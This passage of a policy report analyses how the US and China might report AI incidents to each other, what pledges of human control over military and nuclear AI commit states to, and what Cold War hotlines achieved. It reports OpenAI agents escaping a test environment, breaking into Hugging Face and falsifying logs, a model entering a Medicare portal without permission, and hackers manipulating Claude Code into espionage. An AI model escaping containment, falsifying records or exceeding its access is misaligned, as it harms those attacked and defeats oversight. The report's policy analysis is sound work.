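The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold, defining a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights under EU law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

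California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The term covers injuries or deaths after a loss of control, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Gomez and colleagues read the law as covering theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) only if physical harm or property damage follows. They find only one case that must be reported without confirmed harm, when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a reporting window of about 72 hours, according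 to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

China's national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting. They cover incidents caused by attacks, software faults, human error or natural disasters, and sort them into four grades. Network operators must report the top three grades, usually within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. A leak of data on a million people or a direct loss of five million yuan (about $700,000) is enough to require a report. The rules have no special provision for AI, and the duty to report falls on the operator of the damaged network. A Chinese company whose AI agent broke into somebody else's network would not have to report it under these rules unless its own network was also damaged.

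Separate Chinese rules apply to AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists a requirement that generative AI providers promptly stop illegal content or misuse, correct the problem and inform the authorities. Providers of deepfake services have a similar duty. Both duties mainly concern what a system produces for its users, so they apply more clearly to a forged video than to an agent that escapes during training.

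All these rules cover when companies or network operators should inform their own authorities, and none covers when a government should inform a rival.

### What nuclear safety rules add

Governments have had a rule for reporting nuclear accidents to each other since 1986. On 26 April that year, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government told no other country. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and China later joined.

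Under the convention, a state must notify others of an accident that has released or is likely to release radioactive material, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. This duty applies whatever the cause, even if a private company runs the reactor. The state must immediately report the time, place and nature of the accident, but it can give an assumed cause and correct it later. Each state must also name a contact point that is available around the clock. The United States and China have not yet publicly named one for AI. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty said they would report these voluntarily.

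The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) was introduced in 1990 to tell the public how bad an event is. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl was rated 7. An event that weakened a plant's safety systems without hurting anyone can still reach level 3, so the scale also covers near misses. Governments are expected to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency within 24 hours about events at level 2 or above.

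A scale for AI incidents would help the two governments compare cases at regular meetings, but it would be a poor trigger for an urgent call because a reliable rating can take weeks. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Japanese authorities first rated it level 4, then raised the rating to level 5 six days later and to level 7 after a month.

An AI rule modelled on the convention might require each government to notify the other when an AI system under its jurisdiction has entered, or may be about to enter, the other's networks or territory without permission, and the other government could mistake this for an attack. The rule would cover harmless intrusions, which the OECD treats as hazards and California's law mostly leaves out.

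But the convention has an advantage that an AI rule would lack. Radiation drifts across borders, where neighbours can measure it and trace it to its source, so a government can rarely hide an accident for long. An AI failure can be harder to trace. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered a break-in to its systems but did not know who was responsible, according to a news report quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. It found out only when OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had done it.

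### Four incidents under three rules

Four recent cases show how much depends on the wording of a reporting rule. The Hugging Face attack is the best documented. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents coordinated to escape their test environment and attack Hugging Face for several days without anyone noticing, and that nearly 700 of them took part in the break-in itself. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

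During internal training and evaluation in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had seen records tied to individual patients.

The espionage campaign was a deliberate attack. In September 2025, hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an operation against about 30 organisations in the United States and allied countries, as *The First Large-Scale Cyberattack by AI* (2025) recounts. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic published its findings in November and said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign.

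The last case is the false intelligence report, written with a chatbot, that almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026.

The table applies California's law, China's cybersecurity rules and the definition that Elmgren and Koh proposed for a channel between Washington and Beijing. Their definition covers a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The entries are judgements based on the public facts. The column on China shows how its rules would apply if the same thing had happened to a network there.

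| Incident | California: developer tells the state within 15 days | China: network operator tells the authorities, usually within 4 hours | Elmgren and Koh: one government tells the other, with no fixed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face (July 2026) | Probably, because the agents hid their activity; OpenAI would have had until 4 August | Only if the loss of data, money or service was large enough | Yes, if the attack endangered systems in China |
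| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal (June 2026) | Probably not, because there is no sign of harm or deception | Probably not, because there is no sign of a large leak or outage | No, because it needed no urgent, large-scale response |
| Espionage with Claude Code (September 2025) | No; the law was not yet in force and the known harm would be too small | Yes, if the hackers stole enough data | No, because Anthropic attributed it to a state |
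| False report on the Chinese ship (spring 2026) | No, because it injured nobody | No, because it damaged no network | Unclear; lives were at risk, but the channel is for technical incidents |

The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would probably go unreported under all three rules. This matters little because Australia is an ally of the United States. But if the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, an American company's AI agent would have been inside a Chinese government system, and Beijing would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence. A rule that required reporting any failure the other government could mistake for an attack would cover that case.

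Gomez and colleagues reached different results with a framework that sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert and those that need neither. They put AI-assisted state espionage in the first group, but discarded a case of military AI targeting because the framework defers to existing laws that exclude military systems. Elmgren and Koh would exclude the espionage from the channel because it was hostile. The two proposals therefore disagree most about the incident that most damaged relations between governments.

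The ship case is difficult under any definition. China apparently saw nothing it could misinterpret, so Washington had little reason to call once it cancelled the boarding. But if the crew had reported American aircraft approaching, a quick explanation could have mattered a great deal.

### What the government may not know

In nuclear notification, governments report their own actions, but Al-Sayed points out that the most advanced AI belongs to private companies. Some of the recent intrusions came to light only because the companies reported them. For about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, the US government could not have told anyone who was responsible, because OpenAI did not know either.

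American law does little to close this gap. Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Project Syndicate, October 2026) that no federal law or regulation specifically required AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills to change this had stalled in Congress. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but not to reporting them to a regulator. The administration's Super Intelligence Force was designing ways for companies to report breaches and cyberattacks, but it cannot compel them to report. Some general rules apply. For example, listed companies must disclose material cyberattacks on themselves within four business days. But these rules bind the victim, not the company that built the agent.

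State reporting laws help only a little. A company that took the full 15 days California allows would report far too late for a crisis, and its report would go to a state emergency office, not to whoever runs the channel to Beijing.

The federal government also has limited means to check what companies tell it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its main body for testing models, has an annual budget of only $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin. Britain's equivalent has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

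China's government can demand information from its companies more easily, but several agencies share oversight of them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI models and has recently required safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. The industry and science ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, also have a role. Lee and Hedlin note that China has no central body like CAISI. Many of its most experienced technical specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot require companies to share their best models or internal records. A report of a runaway agent could therefore reach an official who has the authority to act but cannot judge how serious it is.

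These divisions make it harder to choose who should host the channel. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI. The department already runs the centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Russia, and CAISI has agreements to test models from the main American developers before release. On the Chinese side, they propose the Foreign Ministry, which lacks technical expertise, together with the CAC. They also mention that the CAC could take the lead, which would give the channel a more direct link to technical experts. They want the hosts to be civilian so that the channel is less exposed to political disputes.

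The US Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier lead the current talks, not any of these bodies. The Treasury could pass technical messages to CAISI, but each extra office adds delay. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" if they endorse the idea without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds.

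Godek and Elmgren would involve more people from the start. Their proposed dialogue has subgroups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff, both civilian and military, and it leaves physical military incidents to existing defence channels. This would make it easier to reach someone who knew what had happened, but agreeing on a reporting threshold will be harder with more agencies involved.

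Triolo considers domestic reporting systems a precondition, but Elmgren and Koh would not wait for them because building them may take too long. They are probably right that the channel itself can open first. A poorly informed official can still answer some questions from the other side, and each question the official can't answer would show the government what its companies should be telling it.

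### Why a government might keep quiet

A government may still prefer to hide an incident it knows about, because a report can expose a weakness. If Washington tells Beijing that an agent escaped, it also reveals that an American company could not contain its model, and perhaps how the model got out. If Beijing asks about an intrusion, it reveals which part of its network the intruder reached and that its defenders noticed. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and exclude intelligence and accusations. IAPS, the think tank where Elmgren works, recommends a standard text template for the same channel. A form with fixed fields for the time, the affected systems and whether the agent is still active would let an official send a warning during a crisis without having to decide how much else to explain.

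Blame may be a stronger deterrent to reporting. After the Hugging Face attack, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told *The Washington Post*, as quoted by Nonzero, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." A Chinese official who read that would hesitate to report a similar accident. Gomez and colleagues point to aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Elmgren and Koh similarly want a voluntary channel that creates no enforceable obligations.

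No-blame reporting is harder between rival governments, because neither can stop the other's legislators from demanding sanctions once an incident becomes public. It could also protect the company whose safeguards failed, since Al-Sayed warns that a channel between states can obscure that company's responsibility. To reduce this risk, the governments could promise not to use a notification against each other but leave their own regulators free to punish the company.

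The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, is concerned that rules for mandatory reporting could be too broad. It has an interest in fewer duties, but too many trivial warnings would also harm the channel, because officials who receive 50 false alarms a week will be slower to read the next warning. Elmgren and Koh recommend regular exchanges outside emergencies. Governments could report minor incidents there and keep the urgent channel for serious ones.

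Military secrecy is the hardest obstacle. An admiral will not describe a classified operation to a rival to explain a mistake. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposes a separate military hotline that would require very little detail. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, officials could use it to clarify whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Under investigation" may be the most useful answer, because it is often the only honest one in the first hour and gives the other side a reason to wait.

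### Showing that an intrusion was not deliberate

A government that receives a report of an AI failure still has to believe it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

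A denial alone will not persuade Sund, so Norra needs to do something that a guilty government would find costly. Suppose Sund's leaders think it equally likely that the intrusion into the satellite network was deliberate or accidental. Norra could send Sund a full list of the systems its agent had entered and the weaknesses it had used, which would let Sund lock it out. Assume that an innocent Norra would do this 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 20 per cent. If the list arrives, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls to

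(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20 per cent.

If no list arrives, the probability rises to 80 per cent by the same calculation. Norra may have sent no list only because the company has not told its government anything, but Sund cannot see that. Weak domestic reporting rules can therefore lead other governments to suspect an innocent country.

The list would not settle the matter, since Norra could disclose some ways into the network and withhold others. Sund could learn more by watching what happens next. Suppose Norra announces that it will shut the agent down at 14:00, and the intrusion stops at 14:00 everywhere Sund can see. That would show that Norra controls the agent now, but not that it lacked control before. Norra could also pull its navy back from the blockade for a few hours, which a government starting an attack would be unlikely to do.

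Records of the agent's instructions and reasoning would be better evidence of intent. After the Hugging Face attack, the research organisation METR examined the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test scored them. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone ordered them to attack Hugging Face. Sund would have more reason to doubt such records, because Norra could forge them and the agents in the real case had falsified logs. A government could also deliberately release a poorly controlled agent near a rival's networks and keep truthful records showing that nobody had ordered the break-in.

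Outside investigators could examine some of these doubts if both governments trusted them and the company opened its systems. They could do this work in the joint review that Godek and Elmgren propose holding after an incident. But METR published its findings more than six weeks after the attack, and Sund's leaders may have only hours. Norra should therefore begin with what Sund can check in its own logs, such as the accounts the agent used, the addresses it connected from and the minute it stopped.

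## What does a promise to keep humans in control commit a state to?

American and Chinese leaders have promised to keep people in control of certain decisions, first in Lima in 2024 and then, by the American account, in Shenzhen in 2026. Both promises rule out letting a machine start a war by itself, but they do not restrict most other military uses of AI. How much further they go depends on terms neither government has defined, such as "control", "involved" and "major".

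### What the leaders are supposed to have said

In the White House summary of the Lima meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary contains the same commitment. The two leaders also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI, but that wording is too general for an engineer or an officer to apply.

In a CNBC interview reported by The Straits Times, Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. These commitments would differ in practice. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about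 any military decision would forbid this, while a rule about major actions would allow it. The Norran drone that sank Sund's ferry selected its target without human involvement, which would break the rule about any decision but comply with the rule about beginning an operation, because an admiral had sent it on patrol.

Xi's reported words are broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That would cover a hospital chatbot as well as a missile, but it does not specify which decisions a person must make. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had already used much the same phrase in Washington in September, so the phrase is weak evidence of a new military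 agreement in November.

No published joint or Chinese text confirms Bessent's account. Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of the meeting lists AI after drugs, illegal migration and telecoms fraud, and does not mention military uses of AI. It also names no military officer among the Chinese officials who attended. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but the White House did not respond to a request for more detail. A White House social media account posted Bessent's words, which shows that the administration stands by them, but the post is not independent evidence of what Xi said. Xi may well have agreed when Trump raised the point, since he had little to lose by doing so.

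### From the sensor to the order

An older pledge goes further than either of these. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That wording extends the pledge beyond the decision itself to the sensors and analysts that inform it and the launch crews that carry it out. At Lima, Biden therefore accepted a narrower joint promise than the one his government had already made.

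The table shows which stages of a nuclear decision each wording covers, with Bessent's three versions treated as one commitment. The entries are interpretations because none of the governments has published detailed guidance.

| What the software does | Lima (2024) | United States, Britain and France (2022) | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a possible missile launch | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Unclear, because a detection may not be a "military decision" |
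| Combines the evidence and estimates the probability of an attack | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Drafts and ranks the leader's options | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Probably not covered, because a person still chooses |
| Chooses whether to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Transmits the order or launches the missile | Probably not covered once a person has decided | Covered if critical to carrying out the decision | A person must be involved in the launch, but their role is undefined |

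Xi's words could apply to every row, but they do not specify what a person would have to do at any stage.

Suppose one of Sund's satellites detects a flash in Norra. A program classifies it as a missile launch, and a second program compares it with radar data and puts the probability of an attack at 92 per cent. A third program drafts three responses and ranks immediate retaliation first. Sund's president reads a one-page summary, has four minutes to think and approves the first option. Software finds a working communication link, and missile crews turn their keys.

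Sund would have kept the Lima promise, because a human made the decision. It would also have kept to every version of Bessent's account, because the president and the crews were involved. It would have kept to Xi's words too, because no system escaped anyone's control. It would probably have satisfied even the 2022 pledge if an officer had watched each program and accepted its output. Yet the president might have known nothing about the attack except what the software had selected.

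A system that launched missiles as soon as its sensors indicated an attack would break all these promises, though its owner could argue that a leader had made the decision by switching it on. The same argument could apply to Russia's Soviet-era Perimeter system, which reportedly allows a small duty crew to send launch orders if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the crew has lost contact with the leadership. A leader activates the system in advance, but the crew in its bunker may still have to act. Whether this counts as human control over the decision to launch depends on whether a person can make that decision hours beforehand, without knowing what will happen.

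If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding makes an important addition to the Lima promise by covering conventional operations. Norra's strike on the coastal radar involved no nuclear weapons, so the Lima promise would have allowed software to order it. The Shenzhen understanding would require a human to order it if the strike was major, but Norra's admirals and Sund's leaders disagreed about whether it was. The governments could partly solve this by listing targets on which an attack of any size counts as major, such as early-warning radars, command posts and the satellites that serve them.

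### Approval, veto and judgement

Governments can mean at least three things by human control. The first is that a person must approve an action before it happens, which specialists call having a human in the loop. The second is that a machine can act without approval but a person can stop it, which they call having a human on the loop. The third is that a person must understand the situation well enough, and have enough time, to reach their own judgement. Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons often call this more demanding standard meaningful human control.

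Approval is the easiest to write into a procedure, but it can mean very little. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification and fired. Their involvement would have satisfied any of Bessent's phrases.

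How many mistakes human approval catches depends partly on how much time and information the officers have. In an invented example, a Norran program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Officers with ten minutes per target and access to the original images catch 40 of the mistakes. Officers with 20 seconds and only the program's own summary catch five. Norra attacks ten wrong targets in the first case and 45 in the second, although a human approved every attack in both. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

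A veto is weaker still if the machine acts quickly, because the machine will go ahead unless someone objects in time. That may be reasonable for a gun that defends a ship from missiles, where hesitation could kill the crew. It would be reckless for nuclear weapons, because a broken telephone line could block the veto and let a launch proceed.

The standard of judgement would protect people best but require the most from a state. To meet it, Sund might guarantee its president ten minutes to decide, at least one source of evidence that had not passed through the same software, and an adviser whose job was to argue that the alarm was false. If Norra's submarines then moved closer, Sund might have only 15 minutes' warning. Even if software assessed the signal in one minute, the crews would still need eight to launch, leaving the president six. Sund would have to break its own rule or give up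 launching before the missiles landed. A serious standard of human control could therefore limit a country's nuclear posture as well as its software, which helps explain why governments prefer not to define the term.

### Definitions that make a promise cheap

A government can also limit its commitment by choosing what the promise covers. China's 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the source of the Tsinghua glossary's definition, classes a weapon as unacceptable only if the weapon meets all five of its criteria. Removing a weapon's ability to learn would therefore be enough to take it out of that category.

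The weapon would not automatically become acceptable, because the paper describes acceptable weapons separately. They must comply with the laws of war, remain under human control and allow people to suspend them at any time. But many weapons would fit neither description, and the paper does not settle what should happen to them.

The description of acceptable weapons also suggests what "human control" may mean to Chinese officials. It emphasises the power to suspend a weapon, which is closer to a veto than to approval of each attack. If the PLA interpreted Xi's words the same way, it could let software begin an operation as long as an officer could halt it. Bessent's version would not allow this for a major operation. But the 2022 paper is about conventional autonomous weapons, so it is only a clue to how China would interpret a promise about nuclear weapons or military operations in general.

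The Pentagon's much wider definition comes from its Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows wide discretion. American diplomats have said at the Geneva talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level depends on the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation.

The directive does have some force inside the Pentagon. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them, and the rules require realistic testing. But the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it would not govern an AI agent attacking a satellite network or an unarmed drone searching for Chinese missile launchers. Because it is an internal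 policy, it gives China no right to complain, and a later administration can rewrite it.

Neither country's policy would prevent its armed forces from using autonomy much more, and the United States plans to do so. On 30 September 2026, less than a week after Xi left Washington, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd also notes that two bills by Senator Mark Kelly to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI have not passed. The command is compatible with the Shenzhen understanding if people give the orders for major operations, but it will matter more which operations count as "major" once the command expands the use of AI.

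### The other nuclear powers and the United Nations

Russia has published no pledge like the one the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. It has generally argued that autonomous weapons need no new binding rules because the existing laws of war are enough. Before Lima, American officials had publicly urged Russia and China to match the Western pledge. Xi's agreement there left Russia as the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not accepted some version of it. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not parties to the 2022 pledge or the Lima statement.

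The wider American formula has been hard to spread. The United States included it in the first version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in February 2023, but the version that other governments endorsed that November left it out. Most of those governments have no nuclear weapons, so the omission made the declaration more relevant to them. It also left the largest American-led agreement on military AI without the most precise nuclear commitment available.

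States that promise human control over the final decision may still oppose a text that covers more. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. The three Western powers had already promised human control, so they were probably not rejecting the principle. Nuclear powers have other reasons to resist the resolution. It invites states without nuclear weapons to judge systems that the nuclear powers keep secret, and it covers the whole command network, where they want to use AI.

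The same committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It urged governments to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement in the Geneva talks. The United States and Russia opposed it and China abstained. Russia wants the subject to stay in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. The United States changed its policy, having supported the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023. China's abstention is consistent with its support for a ban on only the weapons it calls unacceptable.

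General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but the votes make it difficult to argue that human control has become a universal rule among nuclear powers. These states accept the phrase when they write it themselves but are much more cautious when other countries try to extend it.

### Three presidents in one room

When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders, they could have extended the Lima promise to Russia by repeating the sentence about human control that two of their governments had already published. The full text of their joint statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders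 reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

The statement contains no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The leaders also didn't give a date for the dialogue or say who would take part. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three countries, but neither appears in the statement.

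Accounts differ on whether China has softened its position on arms control. For years it has insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins negotiations. Kang reports that it still does, while the Arms Control Association notes that Xi left this condition out of the statement he released before the meeting. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy, and Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building warheads, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his own, which sounds much like the old condition.

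Talks among the United States, Russia and China would still be useful, because the existing ones have largely stopped. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year about US claims that China has resumed nuclear testing, but their formal arms control talks have not restarted. Russian participation would also make a promise about AI more valuable to China and the United States, since each must plan for a crisis in which Russia's warning systems are running too.

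### A symbol or a norm?

Critics can reasonably call the promises symbolic. Neither country is known to have cancelled a weapon, changed an order or retrained an officer because of Lima, and the Shenzhen understanding has no agreed text. The promises may also reassure people about the wrong part of the problem, because human control can erode while a president keeps the sole authority to launch. In July 2026 more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons. Their assembly warned that combining the two was eroding human control over existential decisions, as Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace*.

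Defenders reply that a modest statement can set a norm and lead to further talks. The history of the sentence that the three presidents repeated in Shenzhen partly supports this view. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed it in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The five recognised nuclear powers affirmed it again in January 2022, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month and then made nuclear threats. The statement was useful to Reagan and Gorbachev, who already wanted to reduce the danger, but it did little to restrain Russia's president when he saw an advantage in raising it.

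There has been little evidence since Lima that the promise led to further talks, because the official AI dialogue lapsed and resumed only after new models had alarmed both governments. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offers a better test of the three-way statement. Before the summit, it argued that a commitment from the leaders, together with clear directives to start talks among diplomatic, political and military experts, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment but have published no such directives.

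The case for a norm is stronger inside each government. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear order. Legislators were already working on the provision before the Lima summit, so the summit did not cause it, but the provision gives officials something firmer to cite than a meeting summary. The Lima promise could work similarly in China if Xi's officials wrote it into military regulations, although outsiders may not be able to tell whether they have.

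A promise that requires no change when leaders make it can also restrict them later. In 2024 neither country was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. If hypersonic missiles or better tracking one day cut warning times to a few minutes, some generals will ask for such a machine, and their opponents can point out that the president has already ruled it out. The Lima promise helps mainly against fully automated launch. It is much less useful to an official who objects to a program that writes the president's briefing.

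Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The governments could use the plan to make their promise more useful by publishing an agreed version of the military understanding, listing the targets that always require a human order, and extending human control to the warnings and options on which a nuclear decision depends. China might resist extending human control in this way while it is building its own early-warning system, and the Pentagon might resist listing the targets. Either objection would at least show which uses of AI the two armed forces are unwilling to give up.

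## What did hotlines and crisis agreements between rivals achieve?

Hotlines and crisis agreements have cleared up specific misunderstandings between rivals and made encounters between their forces safer, but they have rarely restrained a government that wanted to increase pressure on its rival. The most successful was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which American and Soviet naval officers ran themselves. The United States and China have set up similar arrangements since 1998, yet Chinese officials did not answer American calls in 2001 and declined one in 2023.

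### What leaders did with the hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, diplomatic messages travelled so slowly that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broadcast a reply to President Kennedy on Radio Moscow. Eight months later, their governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created a direct link for emergencies. Each government had to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The negotiators chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages would give leaders time to think and would be less likely to contain an outburst or a bad translation.

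Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. An official American commentary on the *Memorandum of Understanding* treats this as a success, saying Washington used the link to prevent possible misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) shows that the messages give a more mixed picture. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, and the Soviet side started every exchange but one.

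The exception was probably the best use of the link. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson told Kosygin that he was sending forces to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had. Johnson had explained the movement before Moscow could mistake it for American entry into the war. Norra would need to give Sund a similarly prompt explanation if one of its AI agents got into Sund's satellite network.

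Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten unilateral Soviet action, "including military", unless Washington stopped Israel, which was still advancing in Syria despite a ceasefire. The two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Johnson made no threat in return and told Kosygin what he was doing to restrain Israel, although he also ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the fighting. The war ended that day. Simon and Simon credit the outcome mostly to the calm American response rather than to the hotline that carried it.

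The link also went unused for more than three weeks before the war, when a frank exchange might have helped most. Once fighting began, the Soviet government worked far more slowly than the equipment. On 6 June, about ten hours passed between the leadership's decision on a ceasefire proposal and the transmission of Kosygin's message, while Soviet diplomats at the United Nations waited for new instructions. A channel for AI incidents could face similar delays if a duty officer received a warning in seconds but needed three ministries to approve the reply.

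By the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, ordinary diplomatic channels were faster than the hotline. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent each other 30 messages that month, only eight of them over the hotline, according to Simon and Simon (2020) in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*. They argue that leaders kept using the slower channel because it was private and reserved for them, which let each act for a while as if he trusted the other. Brezhnev used it on 23 October, after Israel broke a ceasefire, and again on 26 October, after the United States raised the alert level of its forces and Nixon described one of Brezhnev's letters at a press conference.

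This explanation is plausible, but two crises that both ended peacefully are not enough to establish it, and Soviet records are scarce. The most dangerous message of the war, Brezhnev's threat on 24 October to send troops without the Americans, did not go over the hotline. If the hotline is valuable because it is private and rarely used, people would need some other reason to believe messages sent over a busy channel for AI incidents staffed by technical officials.

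### The trigger in the 1971 agreement

The hotline let leaders talk about anything they liked. In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which required each to notify the other immediately of certain events if they could create such a risk. These events were accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation, the detection of unidentified objects by a warning system, and signs of interference with a warning system or its communications.

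The clause on interference would fit the intrusion into Sund's satellite network well. It requires the country that notices the problem to call the other, so Sund would have to contact Norra even before it knew who was responsible. Most proposals for reporting AI incidents focus on the country the system came from, though that country may be the last to find out about the incident.

The agreement's record of use is less encouraging. There is no public sign that Washington invoked it in November 1979, when a training exercise put a false Soviet attack on US warning screens. Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter within days, after the story had reached the newspapers. Moscow did not report the false alarm that Petrov held back in 1983, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Both cases were close to what the agreement was for, but a government gains little by disclosing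 a false alarm it has already dealt with in private. A lawyer could also argue that neither case met the threshold, because training data is not an unidentified object and the danger had passed once officers recognised the mistake.

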